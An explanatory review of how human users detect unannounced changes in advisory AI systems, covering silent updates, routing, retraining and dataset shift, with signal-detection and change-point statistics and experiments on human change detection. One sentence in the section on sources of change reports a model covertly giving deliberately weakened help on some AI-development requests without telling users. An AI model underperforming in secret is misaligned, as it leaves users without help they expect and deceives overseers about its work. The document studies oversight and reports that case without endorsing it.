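# How human decision makers notice when an advisory AI has quietly changed

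## What is a quiet change, and what counts as noticing it?

An advisory AI system makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include hospital tools that propose diagnoses and chatbots that people consult about a contract or a rash. Regular users learn when they can rely on such a system and when they should check its advice. That knowledge remains accurate only as long as the system keeps behaving the same way.

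*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters three findings, a, b and c, into a diagnostic system. The system returns diagnosis x, and the doctor treats the patient accordingly. The system is later updated. When the doctor enters the same findings for a second patient, who matches the first in every relevant respect, the system returns a completely different diagnosis, y. If x and y exclude each other, one of the two patients has the wrong diagnosis, and nothing on the screen shows which.

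A quiet change is any change in an AI adviser's behaviour that comes without notice to its users, whatever the cause. An update that nobody has told a doctor about is one example. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The idea of a quiet change is a little wider, because it also covers changes that the provider lists in a changelog, for the many users who never open it.

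### Where quiet changes come from

The most obvious source of quiet change is model replacement, in which a provider swaps one trained model for another behind the same interface. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten successive releases in nineteen months that the Chinese company DeepSeek offered programmers under the single name "deepseek-chat". A swap can also happen mid-conversation. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations begun with it continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

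Retraining means training an existing model on newer data. Some developers do this rarely, to fix a known fault, while others do it continuously as new data comes in. The results are hard to predict. Hatherley points out that extra training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy, and that just reordering the same data can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals retrain their copies of one system separately, a doctor who works at both can get different outputs for the same input in the morning and afternoon, with no update in between.

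A provider can also leave the model unchanged and alter the instructions or settings around it. These instructions include the system prompt, which is text the provider places before every conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, asking for shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company removed the line after four days. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one ChatGPT model spends working before it answers. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" option too, so people who had chosen that option got less working time than they expected for over three weeks.

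Routing sends different messages to different models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was testing a router in ChatGPT that handed emotional or sensitive messages to a stricter model, one message at a time, and that users learned of the switch only if they asked. Routing can also be disclosed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a system that moves some requests to a weaker model, but shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, under a different restriction, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help on some AI-development requests with no sign to the user, until protests led Anthropic to make the safeguard visible.

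The last source requires no action by the provider. In dataset shift, the model stays the same, but the cases it is used on drift away from its training data. In Hatherley's examples, a hospital installs new record-keeping software that formats the same information differently, wealthier people move into a poor district and bring other diseases, or a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis and people who would have stayed at home come in to ask about it. The new record format can make the model misread its inputs, so the same findings may produce a different diagnosis. When only the patients have changed, findings a, b and c still produce diagnosis x, but x is wrong more often. In that case, a user who kept every old answer and compared it with the new ones would find no difference.

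### What changes for the user

An AI's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are correct, can rise while decisions get worse, because its errors may move to cases where people have learned to trust it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

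Suppose that among 1,000 patients the old version makes 50 mistakes and the new one makes 20. The old version's mistakes all fall among younger patients, whose predictions the doctor checks, and checking catches 40 of them, so 10 get through. The new version's mistakes all fall among patients whose predictions the doctor no longer checks, so all 20 get through.

Errors can move a long way. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score: of the cases that the old version got right, the fraction that the new version also gets right. They trained one simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples, and then another from 5,000. On a standard measure of performance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Compatibility was 0.40. The better model failed on 60% of the cases that its predecessor had handled correctly. (Their experiments with people,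 in which such updates lowered the joint performance of person and machine, belong with the research on model replacement.)

An adviser's style can change without affecting its accuracy. It can become warmer or terser, or use fewer emoji, and be right exactly as often. Slant, the direction in which advice leans when a question has no agreed right answer, is also separate from accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

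### Update opacity, and whether to trust the newer answer

Even if the doctor notices that y has replaced x, she still faces what Hatherley calls update opacity, where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. This differs from the familiar complaint that AI systems are black boxes, because explaining why the current version gives y does not explain why the earlier one gave x.

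A change can be opaque without being quiet. A hospital that emails its staff "version 4.2 is now live" has announced the change but not explained it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, trace this opacity to failures of access. Sometimes nobody logged the information. Sometimes it is in technical files that clinicians cannot reach or have no time to read during acute care. In other cases, clinicians read it but cannot use it because it was written for engineers. They argue that announcing every change would not solve the problem, because trivial notices would bury the few that matter.

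An update does not guarantee a better answer in any given case, so Hatherley argues against choosing an answer just because it is newer, but warns that tired users may do so anyway. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Providers' own records support Hatherley's point. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a starker example from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. That test counts only code that runs exactly as delivered, so a change in format can lower the score as much as a change in logic, but in both cases the code would have failed for a user who pasted it into a program.

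A more careful rule would be to follow whichever version is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on whether reliability is measured over all patients, one district or people with one disease. In the readmission example, the new version is more reliable overall, but the elderly patient in the consulting room would have done better with the old one.

Hatherley also responds to the objection that this holds machines to a double standard, since human experts change their minds without telling their colleagues, and medical guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn. He answers that one can ask a colleague why the advice is different today, that people are less prone to change their judgments drastically after a small change in what they know, and that a single system can influence millions of decisions at once. The point about scale seems the strongest. The point about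 asking is somewhat weaker now that many advisers are chatbots, which will also answer such a question, though a fluent answer may have little to do with what the update did.

### Three senses of noticing

Noticing a quiet change can mean saying that the adviser is different from before, giving it a lower score for accuracy or trustworthiness, or following its advice more or less often. Experiments distinguish these three responses, which everyday speech treats as the same thing.

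In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on whether the advice was right rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed it on 61% of the final trials. Without such feedback, participants' reliance was unrelated to the assistant's quality, though their ratings were still somewhat related to it. The study compared better and worse assistants, which is easier than comparing one assistant with its own past, so the gap between ratings and reliance may well be wider when an adviser changes midway. The gap is not limited to chatbots. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists earlier studies in which people's stated trust in an aid diverged from their use of it, a pattern one group of researchers named the "trust reliance paradox".

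The divergence has ordinary causes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to what a person has noticed. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that one user may follow advice with confidence and another with deep misgivings, and the two look identical in the data. A lower rating need not mean that the user has detected a change, since they may have concluded that the adviser was never much good or that the cases have become harder.

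Which sense of noticing matters depends on whose needs we consider. A developer who waits for complaints needs users to report the change. A patient needs the doctor to rely less on the system when it gets worse, regardless of what the doctor would write on a questionnaire.

### What users have to go on

The most direct cue is outcome feedback, which is information received after a decision about whether the advice was right. It often arrives late, and sometimes the decision itself makes it ambiguous. If the readmission system predicts that a patient will be back within 30 days, the doctor enrols the patient in a support programme, and the patient stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

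Users who have their own opinions can compare them with the advice, but novices, who most need this check, have little to compare. Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning, according to research reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), so users can easily miss an error that matches their own. Obvious errors do make people more alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, several participants checked later tasks more carefully after seeing a failure, but the effect appeared short-lived.

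The doctor with two matching patients encountered an inconsistency. Such pairs are rare in practice, and the doctor has to remember the first patient. With chatbots the cue is also noisy, because an unchanged model does not always give the same answer to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% at which the same version of a chatbot model gave a conflicting answer when researchers asked again.

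Tone and speed are the easiest cues to notice but the least informative about accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes in a chatbot's tone can set off a backlash. A faster reply may mean that the system is doing less work, or only that the servers are less busy. But odd side effects can point to a real fault. During Claude Code's problems in spring 2026, users complained that the model was forgetful and repetitive, and that their usage allowances were running out too fast. Anthropic believes that a single bug, which kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, caused both problems.

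### Hits, false alarms and a readiness to say yes

Someone who reports every week that the chatbot has changed will eventually be right. Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish such a person from a good observer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) credits the theory to a 1966 book by Green and Swets. A report of a change is a hit if the chatbot changed and a false alarm if it did not.

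Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system changes in 50 of 100 weeks. At the end of each week, the hospital asks three doctors who use the system whether it changed that week.

| | Hits (50 weeks with a change) | False alarms (50 weeks without) | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adler | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Dr Brandt | 25 (50%) | 5 (10%) | 1.28 | 0.64 |
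| Dr Costa | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 0 | −0.84 |

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person distinguishes change from no change. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Dr Costa catches as many changes as Dr Adler but has a d′ of 0, having answered "it changed" in four weeks out of five whether or not there was a change. Dr Brandt misses half the changes but has the highest d′ of the three.

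Response bias is a general tendency to favour one answer over the other, whatever the evidence. A common measure, c, is the average of the two z values with its sign reversed. It is negative for people who are quick to say "it changed" and positive for people who are slow to say so. A warning that updates are frequent could make a cautious doctor like Brandt more suspicious, like Costa, and so raise the number of hits without making the doctor any better at telling whether the AI has changed.

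All of these measures need a baseline from weeks when the AI did not change. A wave of complaints after an update means little unless we know how many people complain in an ordinary week. Anthropic had this problem in March 2026, when the first reports about Claude Code were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Ratings and reliance should likewise be compared with those of people whose adviser stayed the same. Real changes also happen much less often than every other week. If the system had changed in only 2 of the 100 weeks, Dr Brandt, at the same rates, would have raised one true alarm and about ten false ones.

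## How many cases would a perfect observer need to detect a change?

If Dr Brandt misses half of the weeks in which the system changed, the reason may be that a week contains too few cases for anyone to detect the change. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, when manufacturers wanted to know from samples of their products whether quality had slipped. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, describe the basic trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which an observer who tries to catch changes sooner will raise more false alarms. A detection time therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

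### Adding up the evidence

Walter Shewhart devised the first quality-control charts, which judged each new sample or batch on its own. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that this wastes the information in earlier samples. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead.

Suppose that an AI adviser's reliability may fall from 90% to 80%, and that the observer learns after every case whether the advice was right. The test then works as follows:

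1. Score the case by how much more probable its result would be after the change than before it. A wrong recommendation is twice as probable after the change (20% against 10%), and a right one is slightly less probable (80% against 90%). The score is the natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio. It is +0.69 for a wrong recommendation and −0.12 for a right one.
2. Add the score to the running total. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero. Without the reset, a long run of good advice would build up a credit that later errors would first have to use up.
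3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

One error raises the total from zero to 0.69. Three correct recommendations then lower it to 0.34, and another error raises it to 1.03. About six correct recommendations cancel one error. Errors are rare enough at 90% reliability that the total keeps falling back to zero, but at 80% it drifts upwards.

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulated a stream of noisy measurements whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The shift was not visible in a plot of the data, but the test, with a threshold of 2, detected it 60 measurements later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also set off a false alarm at measurement 112.

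No other method has a shorter worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, which is the usual standard. Lorden proved this in 1971 for the limit in which false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it holds exactly. The test can therefore stand in for a perfect observer. It takes every case into account, and it is set up with the adviser's exact reliability before and after the change. A real user knows neither figure exactly, and Wang and Xie (2022) note in *Sequential change-point detection* that the test performs worse when the actual change differs from the one it was set up to find.

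### From information to delay

How long the test takes depends on how much each case reveals. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per case once the change has happened. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

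where p₀ is the reliability before the change and p₁ the reliability after it. For a fall from 90% to 80%, D is 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.044. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms.

If γ is the average number of cases between false alarms, the average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, traces this result to his 1971 paper. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains it in terms of evidence. To keep false alarms to one in γ cases, the observer has to collect ln(γ) nats before raising an alarm, and each case supplies D nats on average. For one false alarm per 1,000 cases, the observer needs ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which takes about 156 cases at 0.044 nats per case.

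This rule becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it overstates the delay for small changes. Wang and Xie show that a threshold of b gives more than e^b cases between false alarms, so a threshold of ln(1,000) is stricter than it needs to be. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a finer approximation, which Siegmund published in 1985. For a threshold h, it can be written as

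cases between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D′ and delay ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / D,

where D′ is the divergence with "before" and "after" swapped. The first equation gives the threshold that produces one false alarm per 1,000 cases, and the second gives the delay at that threshold.

| Fall in reliability | Information per case (nats) | Delay by the simple rule | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
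| 80% to 20% | 0.832 | 8 cases | 7 cases |
| 90% to 80% | 0.044 | 156 cases | 62 cases |
| 90% to 85% | 0.012 | 565 cases | 143 cases |

The two methods nearly agree on the fall from 80% to 20%, but differ by a factor of four on the smallest change. Siegmund's figures better estimate the actual wait. Even with those figures, a doctor who consults the system on 20 patients a week would need about three weeks to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. In that time the system would make about 12 errors, compared with 6 for the old version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take seven weeks.

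Delays are long here because a right-or-wrong result provides little information. The detector in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* tries to detect when a language model starts making things up. It uses 33 measurements for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each token provides about 3.5 nats of information, about 80 times as much as one of the doctor's cases. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the simple rule gives a delay of 1.3 tokens.

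### When the user never learns who was right

These figures assume the doctor finds out the correct answer every time. A user who never finds out can still count how often the advice matches their own opinion, but this is a much weaker cue.

Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, and the user's errors are independent of the AI's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the AI is 90% reliable, this happens in 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70% of cases. If the AI's reliability falls to 80%, agreement falls to 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%. The ten-point fall in reliability lowers agreement by only five points because some of the AI's new errors coincide with the user's.

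The information per case drops to 0.0058 nats, close to the figure for the shift that nobody could see in Xie and colleagues' plot. The simple rule gives a delay of about 1,200 cases, and Siegmund's approximation gives about 220. At 20 cases a week, even the shorter delay is 11 weeks, compared with three weeks with outcome feedback.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the user's skill. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement falls from 82% to 74%, and Siegmund's approximation gives about 110 cases. Someone who is only guessing agrees with the AI half the time however reliable it is, so they can't detect the change by this method.

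The assumption of independent errors also matters, because people and machines may well find the same cases hard. If the AI's new errors fall on questions that the user also gets wrong, agreement rises as the AI gets worse, and the user may conclude that it has improved. Agreement may also fall because the user has become tired or met a run of difficult cases, rather than because the AI has changed.

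Comparing opinions only works if the user forms their own before seeing the advice. A user who reads the recommendation first and adopts it agrees with the AI 100% of the time, before and after the change. D is then zero, so the comparison can't detect the change, however many cases the user sees.

### When errors move but their number stays the same

Counting errors also fails to reveal a change when the errors move to other cases, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' example of the readmission system. Suppose half the patients are elderly, and a system is right for 95% of them and 85% of younger patients. If an update reverses the two figures, overall reliability stays at 90%, so an observer who counts only right and wrong answers cannot detect the change, even with perfect outcome feedback.

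An observer who kept separate counts for the two age groups would gain 0.060 nats per case and, by Siegmund's approximation, would need about 53 cases, fewer than for an overall fall from 90% to 80%. But the observer would have to choose beforehand to divide the cases by age. Separate counts for men and women would show nothing if both groups had the same mix of ages. An observer who kept many counts at once would be more likely to catch the change, but each extra count would add false alarms unless the observer raised the thresholds and accepted longer delays.

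### How people judge shifts in random sequences

People don't calculate log-likelihood ratios as they work. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how well people judge by intuition whether a random sequence has changed. In the early experiments, people sometimes overreacted and sometimes underreacted. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) proposed an explanation for both.

In the experiments, a computer drew red or blue balls one at a time, ten per round in the first and third studies and six in the second. It started with a mostly red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to an urn with the colours reversed. The urns could be very different (90% red against 10% red) or quite similar (60% against 40%), and the chance of a switch ranged from about 2% to 20% per draw. Participants knew both settings, so there was a correct probability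 to compare with their answers.

Massey and Wu suspected that people respond mainly to the balls they have just seen and too little to the settings that produced them, a tendency they called "system neglect". If so, people should underreact when the urns are very different and switches are common, because a single blue ball then means a lot. They should be most prone to overreact when the urns are similar and switches are rare, because a blue ball then means little.

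In the first study, 40 participants at the University of Chicago estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. They reacted too weakly to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings. The shortfall was largest in the most unstable condition with the clearest signals, where a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. In the most stable condition with the noisiest signals, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by only 2. This second gap is smaller in points but larger in proportion, so these figures alone are weak evidence for system neglect. A model fitted to all the answers supports it more clearly.

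The second study, with 32 students, was a cleaner test because Massey and Wu matched different sequences and settings so that the correct answer was almost the same. For example, three reds followed by three blues, from similar urns with rare switches, implied a 41% chance of a switch. So did red, red, blue, red, blue, red from more distinct urns with common switches. Participants tended to give higher estimates when the sequence looked like a change and lower ones when the evidence for a change came mainly from the settings. Of the 32 students, 29 showed this predicted pattern in most comparisons.

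In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each success. They were right 64% of the time, against 69% for the best possible strategy, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than that strategy required. Before they first predicted blue, the correct probability of a switch had reached an average of 90% in the most unstable and clearest condition, but only 11% in the most stable and noisiest one.

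This contrast probably exaggerates the bias. In the stable condition, the chance that a switch had occurred by the tenth ball was only 22% before anyone looked at the colours. A student who predicted blue on a whim would therefore almost always have done so when a switch was unlikely. The second study is better evidence because its matched sequences rule out this kind of explanation.

Later work has found the same pattern. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner. On average, participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. (George Wu is an author of both the original and this replication.)

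Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, found system neglect in a different task, forecasting the next value in a series of numbers. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, confirmed the result with 135 students at one university and 139 at another. When the underlying level of the series never changed, students should have ignored their forecasting errors, but they moved their forecasts by 29% to 37% of the error. When the series was very unstable, they should have moved their forecasts by 94% of the error but moved them by 79%. Kremer and colleagues found that overreacting in stable conditions hurt forecasters' performance more than underreacting in unstable ones.

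The bias may not be specific to change. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The paper attributes both errors to people's imprecise sense of how informative evidence is.

If the pattern carries over to AI advisers, users should be prone to false alarms when a stable system makes a couple of unlucky errors, and slow to react when a frequently updated one gets much worse. But the urn task is easier than the one these users face. Even with the most similar urns, each ball provides 0.081 nats of evidence, nearly twice as much as a case does when reliability falls from 90% to 80%. Participants also knew that a switch was possible, how likely it was and what it would look like. Massey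 and Wu acknowledge that people outside the laboratory usually lack this information. They also suggest that people with a stake in the old conditions may be slower to accept that those conditions have ended. This could apply to anyone who has built a routine around an AI system, but they did not test the idea.

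## How well do people detect falling reliability when told to watch for it?

Someone monitoring an automated adviser has to spot each error, whereas the colour of a ball in an urn experiment is obvious. They also have to remember how often errors used to occur and judge whether they have become more common. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how well people do this when they know the adviser may get worse, in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. The data come from an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026).

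### Scratches on phone screens

In the experiment, 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each person worked through 12 scenarios, which began with a training phase, typically of 60 trials, to teach them the aid's normal reliability. This was 75% in some scenarios and 90% in others. They then monitored the aid for another 100 trials, in which its reliability was either unchanged or lower by 5 or 10 percentage points. Depending on the scenario, the aid's errors were either missed scratches or scratches reported on undamaged screens. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become worse than in training.

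The original analysis examined when people pressed the button and whether they were right to. Larger losses led to earlier and more accurate reports. When the aid had started at 90%, people took longer to judge but were more accurate. In the reanalysis, Tan and colleagues asked how large a loss has to be before a person is likely to report it within a given number of trials.

They fitted a statistical model that gives a curve for each starting reliability at trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The curve describes the log-odds that a person has already pressed the button. (The odds are the probability of a report divided by the probability of no report, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) The formula is

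log-odds = α + β × loss,

where α determines how often people report a failure when there is no loss, and β determines how steeply reports increase with the size of the loss. For an aid that started at 90%, α is −2.359 and β is 0.514 at trial 100. A loss of 5 points therefore gives log-odds of −2.359 + 5 × 0.514 = 0.211. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 55% here. The same calculation gives the other probabilities in the table.

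| Starting reliability | Loss | Reported a failure by trial 20 | By trial 60 | By trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by a threshold, the loss that people would have reported in half of the scenarios where it occurred. At trial 100 the threshold was 2.5 points for aids that started at 75% and 4.6 points for aids that started at 90%. At trial 20 the thresholds were 18.2 and 15.7 points. The trial 20 figures are extrapolations, since the experiment included no loss above 10 points, but they show that 20 trials were too few for most people to report even the largest loss tested.

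The threshold of 2.5 points is less impressive than it sounds because participants often raised false alarms. By trial 100, the typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure in an aid that had stayed at 75%. A loss of 2.5 points raised that chance only to 50%. By this measure, someone who pressed the button at random in half of all scenarios would have a threshold of zero.

People were better at telling a 5-point loss from no loss when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%. The figures at trial 100 imply a d′ of about 1.5 for the former and 1.0 for the latter, probably because five extra errors stand out more against a usual 10 than against a usual 25. But people were also more reluctant to report a failure in aids that started at 90%, with a response bias of about 0.6 instead of zero, which may explain why the threshold was higher for those aids. Tan and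 colleagues likewise suggest that a good record makes people more likely to put early errors down to chance.

### Could anyone have done better?

Whether catching 55% of 5-point losses is a good result depends on how much an observer could learn from the errors. If every output had the same independent chance of being wrong, an aid that stayed at 90% reliability would average 10 errors in 100 trials but make 15 or more about 7% of the time. An aid that had fallen to 85% would make fewer than 15 about 46% of the time, so even a perfect observer would sometimes confuse the two.

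By trial 100, such an observer could do no better than count the aid's errors and report a failure if there are too many. At the same 9% false-alarm rate as the typical participant, this method would detect 57% of falls in reliability from 90% to 85% and 93% of falls from 90% to 80%, compared with 55% and 94% for the typical participant. For aids that started at 75%, it would detect 73% of 5-point falls and 95% of 10-point falls, compared with 68% and 91% for the typical participant.

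These results are suspiciously good. Participants had to learn the aid's normal reliability from a short training phase and could overlook some of its errors, yet one of their scores is slightly above the theoretical maximum. A likely explanation is that the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance. The reanalysis does not report whether they did, but in one of the experiments that Strickland et al. (2024) analysed, a 90% reliable adviser made exactly one error in every ten cases. If the phone-screen aid made exactly 10 errors at 90% reliability and exactly 15 at 85%, someone who knew this and counted perfectly would detect every drop in reliability by trial 100 with no false alarms, and 55% would be a poor result by comparison.

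The percentages also describe a participant with an average tendency to press the button, and people differed greatly in this tendency. For an unchanged aid that had started at 75% reliability, the chance of raising a false alarm by trial 100 was 6% for a participant one standard deviation below the average and 75% for a participant one standard deviation above it. Because of this spread, the false-alarm rates for the whole group under the model are a little under 40% and 20%, compared with 31% and 9% for the typical participant.

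The thresholds are also probably less precise than they look. Tan and colleagues turned each of the 720 scenarios into five data points by asking whether the person had pressed the button by trial 20, by trial 40 and so on. Someone who had pressed it by trial 20 counted as a "yes" all five times. The model allows for differences between people but otherwise treats the five answers as independent, which makes the margins of error too narrow.

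### Judging a robot after six attempts

Tan's participants could keep working if they were unsure. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) made people give an answer but let them decide how long to watch first. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one every four seconds. In each round, the student watched until they felt they knew how reliable the robot was, then pressed a button, at which point its reliability could change. They pressed again when they noticed a change and a third time when they were confident about the new level, then said whether reliability had risen or fallen. At any stage they could answer that nothing had changed.

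The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of objects correctly before the button press, and one of the same three percentages after it. Each student saw all nine combinations three times. Furuya and colleagues added ten rounds with random accuracy levels so that students would not learn the three values.

Students gave the right answer in 67% of rounds with a 50-point change and 48% of rounds with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right in only 36% of rounds, little better than picking one of the three answers at random, and reported a rise or fall in the other 64%.

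The students answered after watching the robot sort a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition. The size of the change made no clear difference to how long they watched. Small changes need more evidence, so an observer who always stops after six objects will misjudge them more often. Students who watched longer on average gave more correct answers, but they may have been more careful generally.

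Six objects provide little evidence, but the students did not make full use of it. In rounds where the robot started at 50%, an observer could answer "fell" after two or fewer successes in six, "no change" after exactly three and "rose" after four or more. This rule would be right 83% of the time for a fall to 25% or a rise to 75%, and 31% of the time when nothing had changed, an average of 66% across the three cases. The students were right in 47% of rounds with a fall, 50% with a rise and 23% with no change, an average of 40%. Part of the gap is excusable because the rule assumes that the observer knows the starting level and the size of the possible changes, which the students had to work out for themselves.

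Furuya and colleagues make the same comparison for the other starting levels, but it is less convincing there. For a robot that started at 75%, for example, they count five successes out of seven as evidence both for "no change" and for a fall. An observer can't give both answers, so the published success rates for those conditions are too high to be a fair standard.

The difference between the two experiments may come as much from their rules as from human ability. A phone-screen inspector who did nothing had in effect answered "no change". A student watching the robot had to give an answer before moving on to the next of 37 rounds, and watching longer made the session longer. Using most advisory AI is more like inspecting the phone screens, because doctors, for example, don't have to decide each week whether the system has changed. Users should therefore raise fewer false alarms than the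 students did, but also leave more changes unreported.

### How an estimate of reliability moves

Neither experiment recorded how reliable people thought the aid was from one case to the next, but three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues did, and Strickland et al. used their data. In these experiments, 240 people classified ships on a map, received an automated recommendation for each ship and then learned the correct answer. After every case, they estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be right. The aid's reliability changed during the task, for example from 90% to 75%. Nobody warned participants about the changes, but the repeated question gave them a reason to keep track of reliability.

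Strickland et al. compared several mathematical models of how such estimates change. One of them, the delta rule, treats learning as a series of partial corrections:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate).

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error would lower an estimate of 90% to 81%.

The model that fitted best overall has a person keep two estimates of this kind, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. In one experiment, reliability fell from 90% to 30% for 40 cases. The average learning rates in that condition were 0.04 and 0.31, and people switched when the estimates differed by more than 29 points. Someone with these values who starts with both estimates at 90% would respond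 to the next three cases as follows:

| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 86% | 62% | 24 points | 86% |
| Wrong | 83% | 43% | 40 points | 43% |
| Right | 84% | 61% | 23 points | 84% |

The first error hardly affects the answer, the second halves it, and a single correct recommendation then restores most of the loss. An adviser whose reliability never changes will sometimes make two errors in a row, so a person like this would have occasional brief false alarms. A small, lasting fall in reliability would have a more gradual effect, because it rarely produces enough errors close together to trigger the switch. Without the switch, the slow estimate would need about 17 cases to move halfway to the new level.

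People were even slower when reliability fell only from 90% to 70%. The average low learning rate in that condition was 0.01, so the slow estimate would have moved only about a third of the way to the new level by the time reliability recovered 40 cases later.

Some participants in that condition may not have adjusted at all. Strickland et al. could identify a clearly best model for 83% of participants across the experiments. Among those who saw reliability fall to 70%, the best model for 47% was one in which the participant's estimate of the adviser's reliability never changes, compared with 4% among those who saw it fall to 30%. The researchers suggest that some people may not have been trying to learn the adviser's reliability. Their statistical criterion also favours simple models, so someone who lowered their estimate slightly could have been classified as never changing it.

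### What kind of feedback helps

The people classifying ships saw the correct answer, their own answer and the adviser's answer after each case. Outside the laboratory, users often see only whether their final decision turned out well. This is less useful for judging the adviser, because a good outcome may mean that the advice was right or that the user was right to ignore it.

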